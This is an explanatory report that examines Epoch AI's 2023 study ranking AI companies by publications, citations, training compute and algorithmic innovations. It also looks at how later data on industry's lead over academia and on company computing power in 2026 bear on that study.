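# "Who is leading in AI?": Epoch AI's 2023 study of company research and industry's lead over academia

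## The study's question and the shift from universities to companies

*Who is leading in AI?* (November 2023), by Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen, compares the research records of leading AI companies. All three authors worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies and forecasts the development of advanced AI. Besiroglu also belonged to MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study ranks companies by the papers they published, the citations those papers received, the size of the largest models they had trained and the methods they had originated. Google, OpenAI and Meta did best across these measures.

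"Who is leading in AI?" ranks only companies, although readers often take it for a measurement of industry overtaking academia. Cottier and colleagues gathered papers with at least one author at a leading company, so a university appears in their data only when one of its researchers co-wrote a paper with someone at one of those companies. They took industry's rise as their starting point, citing other people's work as evidence. They also mention the 2023 AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University, which ranked companies and universities together by number of papers and found that Chinese universities had produced the most over the previous decade.

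The study uses three datasets: AI papers from 2010 to 2023 in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers with their authors, affiliations and citations; Epoch's own database of AI models; and a new list of the methods behind large language models.

A training run is the process of fitting one AI model to data. Its size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). An algorithmic innovation is a new method for building or training models, such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The study's adoption count is the number of times a company's innovations appear in ten large language models that the authors examined. Citations per author is the number of citations to a company's papers from a given year, divided by the number of its people who published that year, then averaged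 across years.

Most of the statistics on industry's lead in building AI models are based on Epoch AI's hand-curated model database. The database is now called AI Models, but in 2023 it was called PCD, for "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends". Epoch labels some of the models as notable, using published criteria that have changed over the years. At a recent count, it had labeled 1,128 of 3,731 models as notable.

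### Evidence for the shift

As evidence of industry's rise, Cottier and colleagues cite works including a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The three researchers found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They looked at the ten largest models, smoothed the figures over three years, and measured size by parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as a stand-in for computing power.

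Their figures for papers changed much less. At the leading AI conferences, 22% of papers had at least one industry co-author in 2000 and 38% had one in 2020. This method is generous to industry, since a paper with nine university authors and one from Google counts as an industry paper. Even so, most of the 2020 papers had no company author.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also checked who held the best result on 20 standard AI tests, in fields such as image recognition and translation. Industry, alone or together with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. The company figure includes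 more than research, so the gap in research money is smaller than the gap between these two figures.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked directly at training compute in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. The compute divide is the gap between companies and universities in the computing power they can use for research. From about 650 models, they selected those in the top quarter by training compute for their time. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built around 81% in 2022. Joint teams of academic and industry researchers have built about a fifth since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that these partnerships may have helped industry become dominant, partly by moving academics into company jobs. The gap was wider still among the very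 largest models. Industry labs alone built 16 of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, and academic institutions alone built one.

These two sources are not fully independent. Thompson co-wrote both, and Besiroglu co-wrote the compute paper and the Epoch study. More importantly, both teams took their figures on large models from a dataset that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022, which Epoch AI describes as the origin of its present database. An error in how the curators chose models would therefore affect both results. The figures on PhD hiring, conference papers and test results do not depend on that dataset, and they support the same conclusion.

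### Models and papers in the latest figures

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), also uses Epoch's data and lists 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%), collaborations between industry and academia five, other organisations two and academia one. OpenAI had 19 and Google 12. Academia led the yearly count until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

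Academia, however, produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 12.4% from government institutions and 11.5% from industry. Stanford HAI's figures exclude papers whose authors' affiliations were unknown.

The two measures give different results mainly because they count things of very different cost. One counts publications, defined as English-language papers that OpenAlex files under computer science and an automatic classifier recognises as AI. There were about 258,000 of them in 2024. Many need little computing power, and a university can produce them in great numbers. The other counts prominent models, such as those that beat all others on a recognised test or win a million users. These are much rarer and often need a budget that no university department has.

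Selectivity alone does not explain companies' lead in the model count, because academia leads among the most-cited papers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* sorted the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year by sector. For 2023, it credits 42 to academia alone, seven to industry alone, and 25 to the two together. Industry alone had 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022, and six in 2024, so its share of these papers fell even as companies dominated the model count. Stanford HAI connects the decline with secrecy, since many industrial labs now publish less often or leave out details when they do. A company can release a model without publishing a paper about it, and the model still enters Epoch's database as long as there is reliable documentation that it exists.

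Stanford HAI put academia's share of publications at 84.9% and industry's at 7.1% for 2023. Academia's share then fell by almost 17 points in one year, which is hard to believe. Over the same period, the share of papers with no known country rose from 20.7% to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in data coverage, and the government's share of papers in China rose from 7% to 25%. Some of the apparent move away from universities probably reflects how OpenAlex records institutions. Academia's lead in papers is too large for this to cast doubt on it, but the one-year change is not good evidence of a trend.

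### How far the notable-model count can be trusted

A model is notable if it meets any one of Epoch's criteria, which have changed over time. In early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, the criteria were a state-of-the-art result on a recognised test, more than 1,000 citations, historical relevance, and significant use. Cost was not a criterion then, but by October 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* page included high training costs. Kumar and Manning (2025) list the April 2025 criteria in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast of how many models will cross the compute thresholds in regulation, and Epoch AI gives those of June 2026.

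| Ground for notability | Early 2024 | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| Training cost | not a ground | over $1 million | over $1 million, or at least 1% of the costliest model's cost if that is more |
| Use | "significant use" | over one million users a month | over one million users a month |
| State-of-the-art result | yes | yes | yes |
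| Historical significance | yes | yes | yes |
| Discretion of Epoch's staff | not a ground | not a ground | yes |

The exact dates of the revisions are uncertain. Epoch AI's changelog has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions the criteria. Epoch must have added the cost criterion between February and October 2024 and raised the citation threshold between April 2025 and June 2026. In mid-2026, the database's front page still gave the old threshold of 1,000 citations.

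Both changes tend to help companies. Large AI companies routinely spend a million dollars on a training run, which most university groups can't afford. The 1% threshold also rises with the record. Stanford HAI estimated in 2024 that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, and 1% of that is $1.9 million. Any academic team with a good idea can try to qualify through citations, but Epoch has made that threshold five times higher. Company papers must meet the same citation threshold, but companies can also qualify through training cost or user numbers.

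An expensive model can also qualify on the day it comes out, while a paper may need years to gather 5,000 citations. Academic work is therefore most likely to be missing from the newest years in any edition. When the count of academic models for 2024 came out at zero, Stanford HAI warned in 2025 that this meant Epoch had not identified any, not that universities had built none. Kumar and Manning note that the further a model's training compute is below the frontier, the less likely the model is to meet any of the criteria, and most academic models are below the frontier.

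The number of notable models counted for a given year changes between editions of the AI Index. For 2023, the 2024 edition lists 89 models, of which 51 came from industry, 15 from academia, 21 from collaborations and two from government. The total for that year is 105 in the 2025 edition and 119 in the 2026 edition. The total for 2024 rose from 61 to 98 between the last two editions. Stanford HAI explains that Epoch keeps adding both new and historic models, so totals should grow. But the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, and those for 2017, 2019 and 2020 each fell by three or four. A stricter citation threshold could explain these falls, which added models cannot, because many older models probably qualified through citations. That would place the change between April 2025 and 12 February 2026, the date of the data in the 2026 edition. This is an inference from the totals, and Epoch has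 not announced it.

The shares are also unsteady. In the 2024 edition, industry's 51 models make up 57% of the total for 2023. The 2025 edition gives 60% for 2023 and 90.2% for 2024. Such a big jump in one year is suspicious. Slow recognition of academic work explains some of it, but hardly all, because the 2024 edition already included 15 academic models for 2023, which had just ended. The new cost criterion may have brought in more company models, but it would have done the same for 2023 if Epoch applied it to earlier years. Effort in collecting the data may also have varied. In autumn 2023, Epoch AI was planning a drive to add 1,000 systems, which could have turned up academic models that an ordinary year's search would miss. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributed.

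The definition of a sector matters less, though it affects how borderline models are classified. Epoch counts a model as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from academia and at least 30% from industry. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) still included this rule in its November 2026 update. A company team with one university author in five would presumably count as industry. There were only five collaborations in 2025, so a different threshold would have to reclassify a great many company models to change the overall picture.

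Besiroglu and colleagues noticed the bias in the criteria before the cost rule existed. The version of the database they used admitted models for wide use or for deployment in a notable setting, and they saw that both criteria favour companies, which already have customers. Many of the models that qualified only on these grounds came from industry, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The researchers therefore dropped both criteria and kept state-of-the-art results and historical importance. They also replaced the fixed number of citations with a relative threshold, under which a model had to be among the most-cited tenth of machine learning publications from its own five-year period. This removes much of the disadvantage of recent papers. Academia's share of large models still fell from about 65% to about 10%, so the criteria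 that most obviously favour companies don't explain the decline. However, the 91.6% for 2025 probably overstates industry's share, because it comes from a list that still admits models for wide use and now also admits them for cost.

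## Ranking companies by papers and citations

### How the study counts

Cottier and colleagues chose companies using two counts, each company's citations among the 100,000 most-cited AI and machine learning works in OpenAlex and its number of notable systems in Epoch's model database. They converted both counts to standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations a company lies above or below the average, then added the two scores and selected the 25 companies with the highest sums. Citations alone would have excluded OpenAI because it was so small, and notable systems alone would have excluded the Chinese company SenseTime, which publicised few of its models. Cottier and colleagues call the cutoff somewhat arbitrary. They then dropped two companies that had qualified through a single outlier, which left 23.

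Next, Epoch AI collected all AI and machine learning works in OpenAlex from January 2010 to 1 June 2023, including preprints, with at least one author at a listed company. It merged OpenAlex's separate entries for a company's offices, such as "Microsoft (United States)" and "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)", but kept DeepMind separate from Google because DeepMind had long operated independently. About 14% of the works in the initial list were duplicates, such as one paper posted on several websites. Epoch AI kept the most cited copy of each, which left 66,175 papers.

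For each paper, they counted citations in the year of publication and the next three years, so that older papers would not lead merely because of their age. A paper with authors at two companies gave its full citation count to both. This makes little difference, since only 3.6% of the papers involved more than one of the selected companies. Citations per author follow this formula:

Citations per author = (C₁/A₁ + C₂/A₂ + … + Cₙ/Aₙ) / n

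Here n is the number of years, C is the number of citations to the company's papers from a given year, and A is the number of different people at the company who published in that year.

The formula gives every year the same weight, regardless of how many people published in it. Suppose a company has 10 authors and 2,000 citations in one year, then 100 authors and 2,000 citations in the next. It has 200 citations per author in the first year and 20 in the second, so it scores 110, the average of the two. Dividing the total citations by the sum of the yearly author counts would give about 36.

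The formula also favours companies that work with universities. If one Meta researcher writes a paper with nine academics, Meta gets all the paper's citations, but only the researcher counts as a Meta author.

### Large companies lead in totals and small labs in averages

Google and Microsoft had the most papers and citations overall. The citation totals in this table are each company's number of papers multiplied by its mean citations per paper, so they are approximate.

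| Company | Papers | Mean citations per paper | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10,094 | 43 | 434,000 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 335,000 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 186,000 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | 69,000 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 | 36,000 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 20,000 |

OpenAI had the fewest total citations of these six but the most per paper. It also had the most citations per author, with 96, compared with 47 for DeepMind, 37 for SenseTime and 26 for Microsoft.

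A few very popular papers have a large effect on these averages. Cottier and colleagues also compared pairs of companies with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one company's papers tend to have more citations than the other's. Their results imply that a random OpenAI paper has more citations than a random DeepMind paper about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. For Meta against Google, the figure is only 52%, so their typical papers do about equally well even though Meta's mean is 30% higher.

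### The OpenAI correction

OpenAI's figures needed more correction than any other company's. While checking affiliations in OpenAlex, Cottier and colleagues found a 2017 reprint of the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. The original paper had no company affiliation, but one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, had moved to OpenAI by the time of the reprint, and OpenAlex listed the reprint as an OpenAI paper. OpenAlex also mixed up the authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. The reprint had 18,199 citations, almost as many as the study's final total for all of OpenAI's papers, so the researchers removed it by hand.

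Many OpenAI papers were missing. A search for "openai" or "open ai" in the affiliations authors had written found 236 works, but OpenAlex had assigned only 81 to the company. Even the entry for the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did not mention OpenAI. The researchers took titles from the company's research page, matched them to OpenAlex entries and corrected the affiliations. This added 82 papers, for a total of 163.

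OpenAI's citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, which moved it up only one place in the ranking by total citations. Its citations per author fell from 163 to 96, partly because its average number of authors per year rose by 94%, from 16 to 31, while its citations rose by 54%. That difference alone would have lowered citations per author to about 129. The rest of the fall must come from averaging the yearly ratios, since a year with few recorded authors can have an extremely high ratio.

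OpenAI still ranked first after the correction, but its score fell by 41%. DeepMind may have a milder version of the same problem, since the text search found 1,182 works while OpenAlex assigned it 801. The researchers did not correct DeepMind's record in the same way.

### Other windows, another catalogue and missing years

The ranking of the top companies by total citations hardly depends on how long after publication citations are counted. When Cottier and colleagues counted only citations from the publication year and the following year, the top five stayed the same. With no time limit, the top six stayed the same, although the difference between Google and Microsoft was no longer statistically significant. Citations per author changed more, with Meta falling to about DeepMind's level under the two-year window and rising to about OpenAI's with no limit.

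The choice of catalogue matters more. The researchers matched 42,255 of the papers they studied to Semantic Scholar, another widely used catalogue, where citation counts were 1.9 times as high on average. The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI and 3.6 for DeepMind, but between 1.9 and 2.1 for Google, Microsoft, Meta and the five Chinese companies. The researchers could not tell whether Semantic Scholar finds more real citations or counts some twice. Using its counts would roughly double OpenAI's lead over Microsoft but leave the comparison between the large US and Chinese companies almost unchanged.

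Incomplete coverage of recent papers is a more serious limitation. Microsoft Academic Graph, one of OpenAlex's main sources, stopped adding new entries in May 2021, and OpenAlex had fewer papers for 2022 and, to a lesser extent, 2021. Papers from 2020 onwards also had less than the full window to gather citations. As a check, the researchers split the data into 2010–2016 and 2017–2023. Google and Microsoft had the most citations in both periods, but the second period includes the incomplete years, so the check doesn't show how complete data would have changed the results. The ranking mostly describes the 2010s. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was too new for the publication measures.

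### A count of company-only papers

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) counts journal and conference papers from 2012 to 2021. The study was done separately from Epoch's but uses data from Microsoft Academic Graph, so the two may share some errors. Its company ranking includes only the papers without university co-authors, about 1,500.

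Google, including DeepMind, had more than 74,000 citations, Microsoft nearly 17,000 and Facebook just under 10,000. Together they received almost 80% of all citations to company-only papers. The same three companies lead in the Epoch study, but Google had about 1.3 times Microsoft's citations there and over four times here. Leaving out joint papers probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI is not in the top ten, perhaps because the count excludes preprints. The French car-parts supplier Valeo is ninth, just ahead of Tencent, which suggests that one or two popular papers can decide the lower places.

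Färber and Tampakis also found that company-only papers averaged 83.6 citations and university papers about 17. Without Google, the company average falls to 41.3. In a smaller sample from five major AI conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was five for both. Industry's advantage at these conferences therefore came from a small number of highly cited papers. In electrical engineering, by contrast, company papers averaged slightly fewer citations than university papers.

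### Whether Chinese companies trail

Cottier and colleagues concluded that the top Chinese labs "substantially trail their US peers in research impact". Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers, but every Chinese company except SenseTime had far fewer citations per author than Google and Microsoft. The researchers suggested this might reflect a talent gap.

The difference in citations per paper is much smaller, at least compared with Microsoft. Baidu averaged 19 and Microsoft 23, and citations were distributed similarly across Tencent's and Baidu's papers. Much of Baidu's deficit per author therefore probably comes from having more company authors on each paper. That could mean larger in-house teams or fewer university partners, and neither would show that its researchers were less able.

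The long-term average also hides a rise at Tencent. According to the study's appendix, Tencent's citations per author rose from under 10 in 2010–2016 to over 30 in 2017–2023, about level with Microsoft. The main text's claim that its comparisons hold in both periods is therefore true of Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, which stayed behind Google and Microsoft, but not of Tencent.

The researchers also warned that much Chinese AI research appears outside the venues that OpenAlex covers. Tencent, for example, had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google.

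Later figures weaken the case that Chinese companies generally lag, though none repeats the per-author comparison. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the companies with the most papers in its study of leading AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia comes first with 612, followed by Alibaba with 544, the rest of Microsoft with 407 and Tencent with 203. Meta has 98 and Google 57. Microsoft Research Asia is based in Beijing, so some of the work that company rankings count as American comes from China.

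Stanford HAI found that 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 had a US author and 33 had a Chinese author. For 2024, the counts were 46 and 41. Papers with authors in both countries count toward both. The gap between the two countries has narrowed sharply since the years that most of Epoch's data covers, but these figures include universities, so they do not show that Chinese companies have caught up.

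### Citations as companies publish less

Among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number written only by companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This may overstate companies' retreat, because Stanford HAI counts their joint papers with universities separately. Google had seven papers on the 2024 list, tied with Stanford for the most, so at least one of them must have had co-authors outside industry. The list can also change as citations accumulate.

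Other evidence also suggests that companies are holding research back. For about a decade, companies had attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. But in February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers generative AI research from five companies and six US universities, found some evidence of a broad decline in published work between 2023 and 2024. The decline was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may have been publishing less for competitive reasons.

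*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, although other AI researchers engaged more with industry-funded work. Companies do not always write the papers they fund. A smaller share also does not necessarily mean fewer papers, because the field has grown quickly. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues found that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

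The papers that companies do release can still be widely cited. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Anthropic's 62 papers on generative AI averaged 131 citations each, and Google DeepMind's 969 averaged 72. Citations are a reasonable measure of how much other researchers use a company's published work, but a poor way to rank companies by what they can do, because a company that stops publishing its best results will fall in the ranking even if its research improves.

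Citations also take years to accumulate. Under the Epoch study's citation window, the latest papers with a complete count in December 2026 are from 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, with data updated in November 2026, tracks companies by their model releases, computing resources, workforce, revenue and funding.

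## Ranking companies by training compute and by the methods they originated

### The largest training runs up to 2023

To rank companies by training compute, Cottier and colleagues chose the ten with the largest publicly announced training runs in Epoch's model database as of 1 June 2023, and tracked how each company's largest run had grown over time.

The compute values are estimates from public information. Epoch AI takes training compute directly from publications where it can. Otherwise it estimates it from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI now labels each estimate in the database "confident" (accurate within a factor of three in either direction), "likely" (within a factor of ten) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30).

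OpenAI held the record for training compute in 2023 with GPT-4, at an estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Google's PaLM 2 followed at 7×10²⁴ and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4×10²⁴. GPT-4's estimate is about three times PaLM 2's, and PaLM 2's is less than twice Claude 2's. Even estimates labeled "confident" can be off by a factor of three, and an error that large could reverse the order of Google and Anthropic or erase most of OpenAI's lead.

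Google's AI labs led in training compute for much of the 2010s. OpenAI, founded in 2015, quickly matched the frontier DeepMind had set with its Go-playing AlphaGo systems, and from 2019 Microsoft helped it scale further. Anthropic reached third place two years after its founding. Meta trailed the frontier throughout, coming closest in May 2022, when the gap was about 6-fold. Its place among the study's three leading companies therefore depends more on its citations and methods than on its compute.

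Cottier and colleagues give growth in training compute as totals over different periods, so comparing them requires converting each to a yearly rate. Google's 10-million-fold growth over 11 years works out to about 4.3-fold a year.

| Training compute | Total growth | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's largest run | 10 million-fold | 11 years | about 4.3 times |
| OpenAI's largest run | 1 million-fold | 6 years | 10 times |
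| Meta's largest run | 1 million-fold | 6 years | 10 times |
| Average notable system | 4,000-fold | 6 years | about 4 times |

Google's record training compute grew at about the same rate as the average notable system's. OpenAI's and Meta's grew much faster, but fast growth does not mean that a company is ahead, because a company that starts with small models has to grow faster than the frontier to catch up. Meta's training compute grew as fast as OpenAI's but never reached the frontier.

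The ranking also leaves out training runs that companies kept secret. Cottier and colleagues expected such gaps to be minor but acknowledged that undisclosed runs could change who was leading.

### How the study traced methods to companies

To identify algorithmic innovations, Cottier and colleagues started from a 2023 survey of large language models by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues. They included methods for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and for later stages. The later methods include instruction tuning, which trains an existing model further to follow instructions, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.

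They then looked for the origin of each method, defined as the earliest paper or preprint that appeared to introduce it. The survey or one of the papers on the ten models also had to cite that paper, directly or through other papers. They then read the ten model papers for evidence of which models used each method. This left 26 methods that had at least one company affiliation and that at least one model had adopted.

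The ten models were the largest with enough public documentation. One was Google's (PaLM), three were DeepMind's (Gopher, Chinchilla and AlphaCode) and two were Meta's (LLaMA and OPT-175B). Microsoft and Nvidia jointly built Megatron-Turing NLG. The other three were Chinese (Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Huawei's PanGu-Σ and Inspur's Yuan 1.0). The researchers left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little was public about how they were built.

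| Company | Innovations | Adoption count | Adoptions per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Cottier and colleagues preferred the adoption count to a plain count of innovations because a method's value depends on whether people use it. In practice, the two counts produce nearly the same ranking. For each company, the average method appears in about four of the ten models, so the ranking mostly reflects how many methods each company has on the list.

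That number depends on how finely the list divides the research. Three of the 26 items come from the original Transformer paper: the general architecture, its encoder-decoder form and its sinusoidal position embeddings, which mark the order of words. Two more, the decoder-only Transformer and training a Transformer to predict text, come from a 2018 paper on generating Wikipedia articles, also from Google. A model that predicts text with a decoder-only Transformer can therefore add three to Google's adoption count, although many engineers would consider this one design choice.

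### Testing the adoption counts

OpenAI's second place depends on counting "prompting for in-context learning" as an innovation. This method puts instructions or examples of a task into a model's input so that the model can do the task without further training. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper demonstrated it, but Cottier and colleagues expected some readers to object to calling it an innovation. They report that Meta would rank above OpenAI without it. For that to happen, OpenAI's count would have to fall from 19 adoptions to 12 or fewer, so this method must account for at least seven of the 19.

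The choice of models puts OpenAI at a disadvantage because it built none of the ten, while Google, DeepMind and Meta could all get credit for using their own methods. Google has one model and 14 methods, so its own use can account for at most 14 of its 55 adoptions. At least 41 come from models built elsewhere, though DeepMind, which had the same parent company, built three of those models. Meta has two models and three methods, so up to six of its 13 adoptions could be its own.

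If the count excluded each company's use of its own methods, OpenAI would keep all 19 adoptions and Meta would have between 7 and 13. If it also excluded in-context prompting, OpenAI would have at most 12, and either company could come second to Google, whose first place is much more secure.

Credit for a method can also depend on a close judgement about its origin, as with pre-normalization, which changes where a Transformer rescales its internal signals. Cottier and colleagues credited it to a paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli of Meta, which contained the earliest use in a Transformer that they could find. The paper on Megatron-LM, an Nvidia language model, instead cites OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, and the GPT-2 paper cites earlier work on image recognition. Meta is credited with only three innovations, so its total would fall by a third without this one.

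The researchers dropped some methods because they could not determine where they came from or who used them. Weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, goes back to statistical work from the 1940s. Developers probably often restart a run from a saved copy when training becomes unstable, but they may not report it. Cottier and colleagues call their choices of innovations, origins and models "somewhat arbitrary" and advise particular caution with these results.

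### Joint papers and missing universities

Layer normalization is an example of how the study credits joint work. The method rescales the inputs to a layer of a neural network, using their mean and variance for a single training example, which can make training much faster. Cottier and colleagues credit it to Google and name it beside the Transformer as one of Google's most widely adopted innovations. But *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) lists the University of Toronto as an affiliation for all three authors. The only link to Google is Hinton, who belonged to both.

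Epoch's current rule for models would class LayerNorm as a collaboration, because all three of its authors had an academic affiliation and one also had a company affiliation. Google would still lead easily without it, since a method can have at most ten adoptions. But the example shows that an innovation on the list may have come more from a university than from the company credited with it.

The study also left out innovations whose authors had only academic affiliations, such as the Adam optimizer, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Excluding them was reasonable for a comparison of companies, and the full dataset still includes them. But readers can't tell from the published counts whether companies invented more of the methods behind language models than universities did.

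### Later studies of where methods come from

A later paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), includes universities as well as companies. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, compiled the list to find out how much computing power it takes to develop new methods, but also labelled each innovation by sector and country. By those labels, 29 came from industry and seven from academia.

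The academic methods include significant ones, such as AdamW, a variant of Adam that both models use, and byte-pair encoding, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. Another is FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the Transformer's central operation.

Industry's lead was especially large in methods for spreading training across many chips, where it produced eight of nine. Such methods can require a lot of hardware. A 2021 paper introducing one of them used hardware more than 5,000 times as fast as the single machine used for the original Transformer. The one academic method among the nine used a system nearly as large.

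Barnett's figures are better evidence of industry's lead than Epoch's, but the starting point still favours companies, because companies built both models and developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3. The only other innovation in the catalogue from China is the rotary position embedding, which is also on Epoch's list. Barnett therefore warns that the catalogue probably overstates China's share. The catalogue also assigns each innovation to a single sector, which hides mixed teams, and it leaves out closed models and methods used after pretraining.

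*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) compares the two sectors using their publications and hundreds of models with record results in language and image tasks. Industry teams produced more of these models and tended to receive more citations. The paper also notes that most ideas in AI historically came from academia. Its examples include the University of Toronto's efficient ways to train deep networks and Stanford's ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

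Universities have overtaken companies in the number of papers on language models. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2024, found that Google dominated the early years but that Tsinghua University and other Asian universities had taken the lead by 2024. The number of papers does not show whose methods developers use. Barnett counted the methods used in two models, and most of them came from companies.

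### Why the largest training run is now a weaker measure

The study's compute ranking would be hard to repeat today. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their largest models. Estimates of training compute rely mainly on these figures. Without them, Epoch AI can sometimes infer compute by comparing a model's test results with those of models of known size. A ranking based on such estimates partly measures performance rather than compute.

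Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the training compute of the largest language models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, but noted that data on closed frontier models was limited after early 2025. Compute estimates are therefore least certain for the leading companies' most recent models.

A single training run is also a small part of what companies spend on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of training released models with total spending on computing for research and development. Most of the spending goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the company never releases.

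For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, had disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of those companies' final runs with this formula:

Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. On the chip Denain and Wu assumed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $2.2 million.

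| Company | Research computing spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. The figures also measure spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of operations because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, the pattern is similar at three companies of very different sizes.

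This matters for a ranking because two companies with equally large final runs can have very different research programmes. A company behind the frontier can skip some of the experiments the leaders ran by learning from their papers or training on the output of their models. Denain and Wu thought such companies might spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

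### Who leads in 2026

Epoch AI now estimates each leading developer's total computing power. The figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cover research, training and running models for customers. The unit is the H100 equivalent, the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The table lists these estimates beside Stanford HAI's counts of notable models.

| Developer | Computing power at end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Notable models in 2025 |
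|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 12 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3 (all of Meta) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 5 |
| Alibaba | no estimate | no estimate | 11 |

OpenAI has the highest central estimate, but its interval overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that either could have been ahead. Google as a whole owned far more computing power, around five million H100 equivalents, but it rents much of that to other companies or uses it for purposes such as recommending content. Epoch AI is unsure how much Google DeepMind gets.

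The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling, as described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the main estimate.

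Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

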